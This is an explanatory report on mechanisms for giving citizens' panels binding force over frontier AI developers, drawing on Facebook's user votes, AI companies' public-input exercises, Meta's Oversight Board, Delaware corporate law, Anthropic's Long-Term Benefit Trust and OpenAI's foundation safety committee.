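# How public deliberation could be given binding force over AI developers

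## What it means for a public deliberation to bind an AI developer

Public deliberation is a process in which members of the public hear evidence on a question, discuss it with each other and reach a considered judgement. In an opinion poll, people answer without first going through these steps. In recent years companies, universities and governments have held deliberations on what AI systems should do, what they should never do and how fast to build them. So far the results have been advice, which its recipients could ignore.

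Binding force is the degree to which someone must act on a public deliberation's conclusions, or at least reply to them, and the degree to which somebody else can make them do so. The decisions that matter most here belong to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They now settle much of this in private, with officials or among themselves. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how company heads met President Trump in late September 2026 and signed a voluntary and supposedly "morally binding" agreement to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a standards body, which they fund and no public regulator oversees. Austin also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans favoured independent safety standards even if AI development slowed as a result, but no one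 is obliged to act on that finding.

### How a citizens' panel works

Public deliberation usually takes the form of a citizens' panel, a group that organisers choose by lot (sortition) so that it mirrors the population. People often call a large panel a citizens' assembly. EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, ran a panel on AI with the University of Geneva in November 2025, and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step.

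The Swiss statistical office drew 7,000 addresses at random from the French-speaking part of the country, and the organisers wrote to all of them. Of the 734 people who filled in a questionnaire, 177 offered to give up four days. The organisers then picked 40 of these volunteers by lottery, weighting each person's chance so that the panel would come close to the population in age, sex and education, with some balance of political views. The weighting matters because volunteers are not typical. Graduates made up 44% of the people who answered the questionnaire and 49% of the volunteers, and the draw brought them down to 37.5% of the panel. The draw did less well on politics, as people on the right were 11% of respondents and 8% of the panel. Weighting can also do little to correct for the 97% of addresses that produced no volunteer.

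The forty participants met over two weekends. On the first day they heard a lecture on how AI works and talked with two members of the national parliament. On the second they heard from more experts, drafted a list of problems in small groups and voted, and by the evening they had eight clusters of issues. They cut these to five on the third day. On the fourth they wrote proposals, debated them in full session, voted where they had to choose and corrected the wording together. Their 20 proposals include a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Because the panel had no legal standing, it could do little more than present them "in the hope that they will be well received".

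The Swiss panel was a respectable process by the standards of the field. *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* (Chwalisz, 2020) sets out what the OECD recommends: at least four full days in person, a wide range of evidence, and a co-ordinating team at arm's length from the commissioning authority. That authority should also promise publicly to respond to the panel's recommendations or act on them. The Swiss panel had the four days and the experts, but no commissioning authority with the power to carry out its proposals.

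The OECD's test for impact on policy is low. Chwalisz counted 289 deliberative processes that met it, but a case qualified if a public authority had started it and decision makers had agreed to respond to the result, so a process could qualify even if they rejected the recommendations. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) reports a recurring complaint that citizens deliberate and publish their recommendations, then get an opaque official response or none.

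According to the AI & Democracy Foundation's *Frequently asked questions* (2026), panels can give a yes or no, choose among fixed options or divide a budget, as well as make open-ended recommendations. They suit questions about values and trade-offs better than technical questions about the effects of an action. The form of the answer makes a large difference to its binding force, because an outsider can check whether a company obeyed a "no" but can hardly check whether it "promoted healthy use".

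### The decisions at stake

Five decisions by developers come up again and again:

- Starting a training run, which commits a large amount of computing power to building a new model.
- Internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of a model, often before or without any release.
- Release, which makes the model available to customers or the public.
- Changing the model constitution, the document that states how a model should behave and that the developer uses in training it. Landemore (2026), in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, notes that a small team inside Anthropic wrote the one it published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.
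- Changing the safety framework, the developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if they appear.

The safety framework shapes a developer's other decisions. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, object that these evaluators still judge the models against risk thresholds that the labs define themselves. They want a citizens' assembly to set the pace of frontier development instead. That pace results from many training runs, deployments and releases, so the assembly would need control over at least some of them.

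A panel that meets only just before a model's release meets after the company has begun training the model and put it to work on its own code. Outsiders can see a release, but they usually can't see either of these earlier steps.

Not every decision a developer makes needs to go to a public panel. Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) argue in *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* that the moral case for sharing a decision is stronger when it leaves third parties better or worse off, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are big enough to justify the expense of the process. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release and major changes to the behaviour of models that many people depend on economically or emotionally.

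### Degrees of force

Between a company that may bin a panel's report and a company that must obey it lie several intermediate arrangements. From weakest to strongest:

| Degree | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | The Swiss panel publishes 20 proposals |
| Duty to consult | Hear the panel before deciding | A law requires a panel before each major release |
| Duty to respond | Answer in public and give reasons for any rejection | A developer has 60 days to reply to each recommendation |
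| Default | Comply, unless it rejects the recommendation by a set procedure, with reasons | A panel's rule takes effect on 1 March unless the board votes it down and publishes why |
| Condition | Comply, or go without some benefit | A government buys only models that follow a constitution chosen by citizens |
| Veto | Wait for the panel's consent | No release until the panel votes yes |
| Full decision | Carry out what the panel decides | The panel writes the release rule and the company applies it |

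The order is rough. Advice can carry weight without any law behind it. Landemore hopes that a global AI constitution would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces, though governments lose some reputation when they flout it. And a default that is easy to override binds a developer little more than a duty to respond does.

How strongly a condition binds a company depends on how much the company wants the benefit attached to it. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would choose three model constitutions. Federal contracts would go only to developers that adopt one of them. A developer could refuse and forgo the contracts. Frazier expects few to refuse, which seems right for a company that does a lot of business with the government but much less certain for one that sells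 mostly to consumers.

### Four questions to ask of any mechanism

The degree of force is how strongly a panel's answer constrains a company once it exists. Whether the arrangement works in practice also depends on what gives the panel its authority, what triggers it, what information it gets, and what happens if the company ignores it.

The Swiss panel does badly on most of them. Its authority came from a university's invitation, it met because the organisers chose to convene it, and nothing happens to a developer that ignores its report. It does better on information, but its members worked from expert talks and had no access to developers' unpublished test results.

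Frazier's council would get its authority from the government's purchasing rules, so a company that ignored it would lose government contracts without anyone having to sue. The council would review the constitutions every two years, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, could reconvene it sooner if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Members would have three months of briefing and the Center's analysis of how models behave under each constitution. The briefing is probably the weakest part of the plan, because experts from industry would help compile the material for the people who choose the industry's rules.

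Of the four, the trigger is the easiest for a company to keep under its own control. A developer that promises to obey every panel it convenes can avoid being bound by never convening one. This is why the AI & Democracy Foundation wants labs to make irrevocable commitments under which certain high-stakes decisions would automatically trigger public participation. Another remedy is a permanent panel, which would already exist when a decision arises. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* (2026) reports a recommendation that the UK government set up a standing assembly on AI and society.

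Some emergencies leave no time for any panel. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance within which officials may act fast. An assembly could also judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately.

### The Democracy Levels framework

Ovadya and colleagues offer the most developed scale for measuring how much power a company has handed over to a democratic process. The scale starts from a "unilateral authority", such as a company that decides alone, and each level transfers one more of five roles: informing a decision, specifying the options, making the decision, starting the process, and governing the system as a whole. Their running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

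- Level 0: the company writes the rules by itself.
- Level 1: a panel makes recommendations. The company chose the question and the timing, and it interprets the answer.
- Level 2: the panel produces finished rules, which apply as written unless the company amends or vetoes them under criteria or a procedure fixed beforehand.
- Level 3: the company has no veto. The rules apply unless a process agreed in advance finds them infeasible, for instance technically or legally.
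- Level 4: the company also gives up control of the timing. A panel updates the rules every year, or whenever a newly trained model is about to go into use.
- Level 5: democratic bodies that check one another decide when and how such panels meet.

The veto at Level 2 belongs to the company, whereas the veto in the table above belongs to the panel. The framework has no level for conditions because it covers what an authority gives away, and a condition usually comes from a third party such as a government.

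A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a developer with release decisions at Level 2 and the document that governs model behaviour at Level 4. Their checklist for choosing a level partly explains the difference. Wide effects on the public and a need for many perspectives favour a higher level, while emergencies and private operational matters favour a lower one. Revisions to a behaviour document depend on values and can be scheduled, while a release may involve a newly discovered security flaw.

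Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what Facebook and Instagram take down or leave up, is a real example of the same split. Ovadya and colleagues put its rulings on individual posts at Level 4, within a very small remit, and its recommendations on wider policy at Level 1. They also rate it below Level 1 for representation. Frazier describes its members as elite lawyers, former policymakers and figures from major civil society groups, so the rulings that bind Meta come from a group quite unlike the public.

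The framework names three prerequisites for giving a panel more power. The process must be representative, informed, hard to manipulate and clear to people who did not take part. The company must be able to delegate, which means fitting panels into its routine, committing to the results and having some technical or legal means of binding itself. There must also be trust, including public awareness of the process and watchdogs strong enough to complain effectively. Ovadya and colleagues expect a backlash if a panel gets more power than its quality justifies.

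A public deliberation can be well run and still have no binding force. One of the paper's examples is an imaginary UK assembly of 100 people who spend 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion. It has independent facilitators, a broad range of experts and a government that promises a public reply, but it binds no one. The paper's scorecard rates commitment separately from the ability to bind, and a company can score well on commitment by issuing a press release.

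### One recommendation at every degree

Suppose a panel recommends that developers not release models that pass themselves off as human. Such a recommendation is plausible, since 90% of respondents in the Swiss survey wanted AI systems always to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Suppose also that a developer is about to release a voice assistant that, in testing, told one caller in 200 that it was a person.

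If the recommendation is only advice, the company can release the assistant on Tuesday without ever mentioning the panel. Under a duty to consult, the company must hear the panel first, and a critic could object if it didn't. The company can still release the assistant unchanged afterward.

Under a duty to respond, the company must explain its decision. It might write that one call in 200 is rare and that a fix is coming. It still releases the assistant, but its reasons are on record, and a journalist or regulator can ask about the fix six months later. Under a default, delay no longer helps the company, because the assistant isn't released if the board does nothing. To release it, somebody has to vote to overrule the panel and sign the explanation.

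When a benefit is conditional on compliance, the company can still refuse to comply and give up the benefit. It can release the assistant as it is and lose its government customers, or repair it and keep them, and it will presumably choose whichever costs less. If the benefit is a licence it can't operate without, it has almost no choice.

Under a veto the company needs a yes for this particular model. It may come back with an error rate of one in 5,000 and ask again, and every week of waiting is now at its own expense. The panel can refuse, but it can't order the company to build something different. With a full decision it can go further, setting the permitted error rate and the test that measures it, and the company must apply both even if its own safety framework would have let the assistant through. (Whether a group chosen by lot ought to hold that much power is a separate dispute.)

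At the weak end of the scale, nobody has much reason to argue over what "pass themselves off as human" means. From the condition upwards, a lot of money depends on whether the phrase covers cases such as a cartoon voice or a model that dodges the question of whether it is human. The company will want to run the test itself, and if it does, it can regain a fair part of what it gave up. It may also say that no developer can guarantee an error rate of zero. That could well be true, and under a Level 3 arrangement the outcome would then depend on whoever rules on feasibility.

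## Company promises to follow public input

A company can promise to follow the public's answer without waiting for legislation. Facebook made such a promise in 2009, and its users voted three times before the company withdrew it. The votes concerned terms of service rather than AI, and nobody organised a deliberation beforehand. Still, no frontier AI developer appears to have promised as much.

### Facebook's user votes

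In early 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service and told users only through a notice on a company blog, according to a legal column on FindLaw. After an outcry it restored the old terms, and Facebook (2009) announced a new procedure. Users would comment on proposed policies, the company would reply to the main comments, and some proposals would go to a vote. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. The procedure did not cover the timing or rollout of products. EPIC, a US privacy group, reported in *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) that under the later rules a proposal went to a vote if it drew more than 7,000 comments.

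The first vote, in April 2009, was on new terms that Facebook had drafted and revised after comments. The site had about 200 million users, so the threshold was 60 million votes. The Associated Press' *Facebook users' vote ending way short of threshold* (2009) reported about 609,000 votes by the last morning of voting. Roughly three quarters of the voters wanted the new terms. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that Facebook then said it would ignore the threshold and treat the result as valid.

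In 2012 Facebook users voted twice against changes the company wanted. Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* includes Facebook's statement on the June vote, and Schrage, the company's head of communications, gave the December figures in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012). Both times Facebook called the result advisory and adopted the changes. The December changes also deleted the voting clause (ABC News, *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook*, 2012), so that vote was the last.

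| Vote | Users | Votes needed | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | Over 600,000 | 0.32% | About 75% for the new terms | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% against the changes | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 1 billion | 300 million | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% against the changes | Adopted them and ended voting |

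For the December 2012 vote to bind Facebook, 300 million users would have had to vote within seven days. That is close to the population of the United States at the time and about 450 times the number who voted. Users had practically no chance of reaching this threshold, which was set as a percentage of users and so grew fivefold with the site between 2009 and 2012. Starting a vote remained quite easy because it still took 7,000 comments.

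During the June vote, a commentary from the Oxford Internet Institute called the process a farce and said Facebook had designed it to miss the quorum. Schrage answered that the company had emailed users and put notices in their news feeds. It is hard to establish what Facebook intended in 2009, but it waived the threshold for the vote that went its way and relied on it for the two that didn't.

Facebook had a fair point about turnout. Fewer than one user in a thousand voted, and these self-selected voters may have had little in common with the other billion users. A citizens' panel largely avoids this problem because its members are chosen by lottery, so 300 million people don't have to take part. A company that wanted a way out of following the panel's decisions would need a different condition, such as a clause about feasibility.

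### What AI companies did with public input

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the best-documented exercise in public input on AI. As Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. The organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The rest used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones. They contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes, but didn't discuss the statements with each other, so the exercise was closer to an elaborate poll than a deliberation.

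The organisers moderated the list down to 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, reasoning that the model couldn't do it. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023 but would be much less reasonable for a model that can send email.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in the two groups. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the groups split 95% to 40%, it scored only 0.38, so a large group couldn't outvote a small one. The organisers wanted 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so they set the cut-off at 0.723, which the first example would have narrowly missed.

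Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. Huang and colleagues found that the public's model was less biased on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and maths. The effect on Anthropic's products was small. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from the exercise, that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

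In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that also explains the company's reasons to the model (Anthropic, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026). The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that the document neither mentions the 2023 experiment nor uses its lessons, even though the public's constitution had overlapped with the company's by only about half. The experiment had shown that the public would write something different and that Anthropic could train a model on it, but nothing obliged the company to repeat it.

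OpenAI began by funding outside experiments, offering ten grants of $100,000 each in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) for trials of democratic processes to decide what rules AI systems should follow. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

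In 2025 OpenAI ran its own public input exercise on the Model Spec, its equivalent of a model constitution. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States and all able to read English. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Spec. Each person looked at between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four replies to each and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Spec matches participants' views, since OpenAI concedes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it read the Spec.

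Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and an AI model did the same in a parallel process. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. The company didn't check with participants that the proposals reflected what they meant. It was also less willing to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had more influence over the less important ones.

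Meta's Community Forums came closer to deliberation because participants talked to each other in small groups online. Landemore reports that Meta held the first in 2022 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in Meta's virtual-reality platform. Forums in 2023 and 2024 each had over 1,000 participants and covered generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Landemore wants Meta to turn these "one-off pilots measuring sentiment" into a standing institution.

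The consultations that Anthropic has published in 2026 are broader but no more binding. An AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users what they wanted and feared from AI. The users did not vote on any rules, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) quotes some of their answers in describing AI's benefits. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" the constitution. One session led Anthropic to give Claude a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments during a task, and Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. Outsiders' ideas can therefore reach an experiment quickly, but Anthropic decides which ones to try.

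### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has bound itself much more tightly in one narrow area, the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. Under the board's 2019 charter, Meta must carry out each ruling promptly unless doing so could break the law. It must also apply the ruling to identical posts in a similar context where that is technically and operationally feasible.

To keep the board independent, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust. The trustees oversee a separate company that pays the board's members, so Meta can't cut the pay of a member who rules against it. Meta also can't change the charter alone, because a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board must agree to any amendment. Facebook's users had no such protection in 2012, when the company ended user voting after a vote went against it.

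On the board's wider policy advice, Meta has accepted only a duty to respond, normally within 60 days.

The ruling on Donald Trump's account shows how the two kinds of answer work together. In May 2021 the board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend the account after the attack on the US Capitol, but found that an indefinite suspension had no basis in the company's rules. It required Facebook to reconsider and choose a proper penalty within six months, but left the length of the suspension to the company, which chose two years.

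Obeying a ruling on one post costs Meta little, and anyone can check whether the post is back, but a release decision may be worth billions to an AI developer, and outsiders would struggle to check compliance. The trust protects the people who make the rulings, but it gives a user whose post stays down no obvious right to sue. If Meta ignored a ruling, the main consequence would be that everybody could see it.

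### What could make a promise enforceable

Facebook's voting clause was part of its terms of service, which are a contract. But a court can enforce a promise only as the company wrote it, so a user who sued in December 2012 would have had little to complain about. Facebook had promised to obey votes with turnout above 30% and kept its word, treating votes with lower turnout as advice.

Most statements by AI developers are even harder to enforce in court. A contract generally needs another party, definite terms and something given in exchange, and a blog post about listening to the public seldom has any of these. A developer could supply them by signing an agreement with an organisation, which would convene a panel in return for the developer's promise to apply the panel's answer or pay a fixed sum. Without the fixed sum, a lawsuit might achieve little, because courts mostly compensate financial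 losses and the organisation would have hardly any. The two parties could also agree to cancel the contract, so it would matter a lot who the organisation was and who funded it. A promise in the company's charter, by contrast, can place duties on its directors.

Abiri describes a dispute over military use of Claude that was about contract terms rather than Anthropic's published constitution. Anthropic had said it wouldn't necessarily train models for the US military on that constitution. When the Department of Defense demanded Claude for "all lawful purposes" in February 2026, Anthropic relied on contractual limits in refusing to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the military went on using Claude in its strikes on Iran. Abiri concludes that neither a constitution nor a contract can replace public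 institutions. A smaller problem is that even a constitution written by a citizens' panel would govern only the models that Anthropic chose to train on it.

Consumer-protection law can apply even without a contract. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. After EPIC and other groups filed complaints about Facebook in 2009 and 2010, the FTC reached a settlement with the company that restricted how it could change users' privacy settings. A developer that advertised "our users decide the rules" and then secretly overruled them might well face a similar case.

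But the commission decides whether to bring that case. Members of a panel that the company ignored can't sue under the federal statute, though some state laws let consumers sue. The law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to recommend vague promises, because "We will apply the panel's rules by 1 March" can turn out to be false, while "we hope these conversations might inform our work" practically can't. A company can also usually drop a promise going forward if it says so openly.

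That leaves reputation, which protects a promise only while enough people are watching and breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Abiri gives the example of advertising. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described ads as a "last resort" in 2024, and the company announced personalised ones in January 2026. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey of the two fields, discusses the experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI and why such methods haven't caught on. It finds that AI companies have no strong incentive to decentralise control of their models. A company that gave up control voluntarily would put itself at a disadvantage to competitors that kept theirs.

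### Who sets the agenda

Claudia Chwalisz, who wrote the OECD's principles for deliberation and founded the non-profit DemocracyNext, doubts that better promises would be enough. In a talk summarised in demnext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Chwalisz complained that the labs set the agenda for their exercises and often leave key questions off it, that the results remain advisory, and that the processes fall short of democratic standards, for instance by running only online or filtering out people who know little about AI. Chwalisz also asked whether a deliberation commissioned by the company it is meant to govern can ever be real oversight, or is just a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

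The exercises above largely support this claim. OpenAI picked the prompts, Anthropic decided which statements were in scope, and Facebook excluded product launches from its votes from the start. None of the AI consultations asked whether the company should train or release its next model. A binding promise wouldn't fix that, since a company could obey the public on chatbot manners and never ask it about anything else. Chwalisz still calls the experiments building blocks.

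*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes publicly drafted constitutions for state-backed models, arguing that a state can claim a democratic legitimacy that a commercial developer can't. Such a constitution would govern only the state's own model, not commercial ones such as Claude and ChatGPT.

Landemore's August 2026 essay accepts much of the criticism but turns to the companies anyway, because she thinks nobody else can consult the world quickly enough. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, and Gemini and Meta AI have audiences of similar size. She proposes a consultation in three tiers:

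- AI models would question people around the world about what they want from the technology and what it should never do, and would draft a short global constitution within months. The results could also show where regions disagree.
- People would then deliberate with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
- Local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace it.

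Landemore acknowledges that the first tier's participants would be AI users rather than a representative sample, and that a lab's model would summarise what they said. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey and found that their answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in any of 88 countries. If several models drafted and debated the text, critics could check the record, but a few labs would still control all the models. She proposes the third tier as a remedy and asks governments to give it money, official standing and a commitment to act on the results.

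Until then, the companies would still make the final decisions. Landemore compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and adds that those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. Those penalties could hurt a developer, but someone would have to be willing to impose them, and some of the most likely candidates are companies and governments that the constitution is supposed to restrain.

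The comparison with the Declaration also conflicts with Landemore's timetable. She wants a draft within months because there may be little time left to influence AI. The UN adopted the Declaration in 1948, but the two treaties that put most of it into binding law took effect only in 1976. If she is right, a document that gains its weight "over decades" would come too late for the decisions that worry her most, even if the companies collected the answers quickly.

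## Charter, trust and board provisions

Facebook could delete its voting clause because it controlled the document containing the clause. A company has less control over its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with a US state, often called its charter. Directors must obey the certificate and need shareholders' agreement for any important change to it. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so Delaware law determines how much power a clause in their certificates could move from the board to a citizens' panel. Neither company has such a clause, but both have given a body other than their ordinary shareholders the power to choose directors, and a panel could use the same legal devices.

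### What Delaware law allows

Under section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. If the certificate gives a power to someone else, that person exercises it in place of the board. Delaware courts have upheld such limits on directors when they were in the certificate and didn't conflict with other state law.

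A panel can choose a director but can't be one, since section 141 requires every director to be a natural person. The certificate may give a class of shares the right to elect certain directors and give those directors more than one vote each. Only the holders of that class can then remove them without cause.

The safest place for a panel's powers is the company's certificate of incorporation. In 2024 Delaware judge Travis Laster struck down much of a private agreement that required an investment bank's board to get the founder's consent for a long list of decisions. Such agreements were common, but Laster held that section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which gives the board authority to manage the company, prevailed over market practice. Within months the state legislature allowed companies to make many agreements of this kind with their shareholders, but a citizens' panel normally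 has no shares and so could not rely on that change.

Shareholders can't amend a certificate of incorporation on their own initiative. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, in the version in force since August 2026, the board must first propose the change, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must then approve it. If the change would harm the special rights of one class of shares, that class also votes separately. If the certificate requires an 80% vote for some decision, removing that requirement also takes an 80% vote.

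OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, companies that seek profit but name a public purpose in their certificates of incorporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated purpose. Under section 365, however, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Their decisions stand if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and didn't do something that no sensible person would approve.

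Only shareholders can sue over this balance, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the company between them. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters had expected, 2% of the company would be worth $30 billion, which is 15,000 times the $2 million now required. Two thousand people with $1,000 of stock each could now sue together, though they would probably lose because the test for directors is so lenient.

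### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought the usual rules made directors answer only to investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. It shares Anthropic's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

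The Trust's power comes from special Class T shares, which pay nothing but let it elect directors. At first the Trust elected one of five. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority of the board.

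The Trust's majority on the board lasted about a month. One of the directors it had chosen resigned in May, and the trustees hadn't replaced him by early October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break a tie.

Before the listing, Anthropic changed the other half of the structure. In September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, it asked shareholders to approve special voting shares for its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October to sell stock to the public, sets out the result:

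| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
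| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's share does not expire. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that after the founders' share disappears, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it hard for anyone to replace the board quickly.

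The trustees can't order Anthropic to do anything. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the filing denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees dislike a planned release, they can complain to their directors or replace them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the Trust can stop company decisions, but it can do so only indirectly. Anthropic must also warn the Trust before some major steps, which loops says include transferring a sufficiently capable model. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which examines an earlier version of the certificate, found that the Trust would get five calendar days' notice before a transfer of half the voting power. That is enough time for five trustees to respond, but not for a citizens' panel that has yet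 to choose its members.

Nobody outside the Trust votes on who joins it. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, and they and their successors have chosen the rest. In 2026 the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They joined the heads of a health charity and a national security think tank. The trustees don't look like a cross-section of the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

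It is harder to establish who can change the Trust. Anthropic expected most changes to need the trustees' consent, but "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without it. The certificate that loops read in October contained no such override, so the override is presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting founders and employees, the people the Trust is meant to check, overrule it if they act together.

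The public can't enforce the Trust's purpose of serving humanity's long-term benefit either. According to the lawyers who described the design, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

Because OpenAI began as a charity that later controlled a business, public officials had power over it that they lacked over Anthropic. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26% of the shares and special rights to appoint all of the Group's directors and remove them at any time.

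The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charitable assets, and either could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to oppose it in return for several conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' returns.
- A safety and security committee remains part of the Foundation. It can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
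- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and not on the Group's, but may attend the Group's board meetings.
- The Foundation must warn the Delaware attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the committee can therefore stop a release directly if its members think the model is too dangerous, even if the company's safety framework would allow it. The first condition also goes further than Delaware's ordinary rule, because directors no longer have to weigh safety against profit.

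It is less clear how independent the committee is in practice. When the restructuring took effect, the same people sat on both boards, except for the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. A Foundation director who voted to halt a release would therefore usually also help run the company that wanted to sell it. Soon afterwards, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee doesn't need to use its power or is afraid to.

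The attorneys general can enforce the conditions, and voters elect both of them, so OpenAI's arrangement is closer to democratic control than Anthropic's. But the attorneys general decide for themselves whether to act, and an ordinary user has no right to sue over a release that the committee should have stopped. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of direction relied heavily on the money he had given when it was a charity, and very few people could make that argument.

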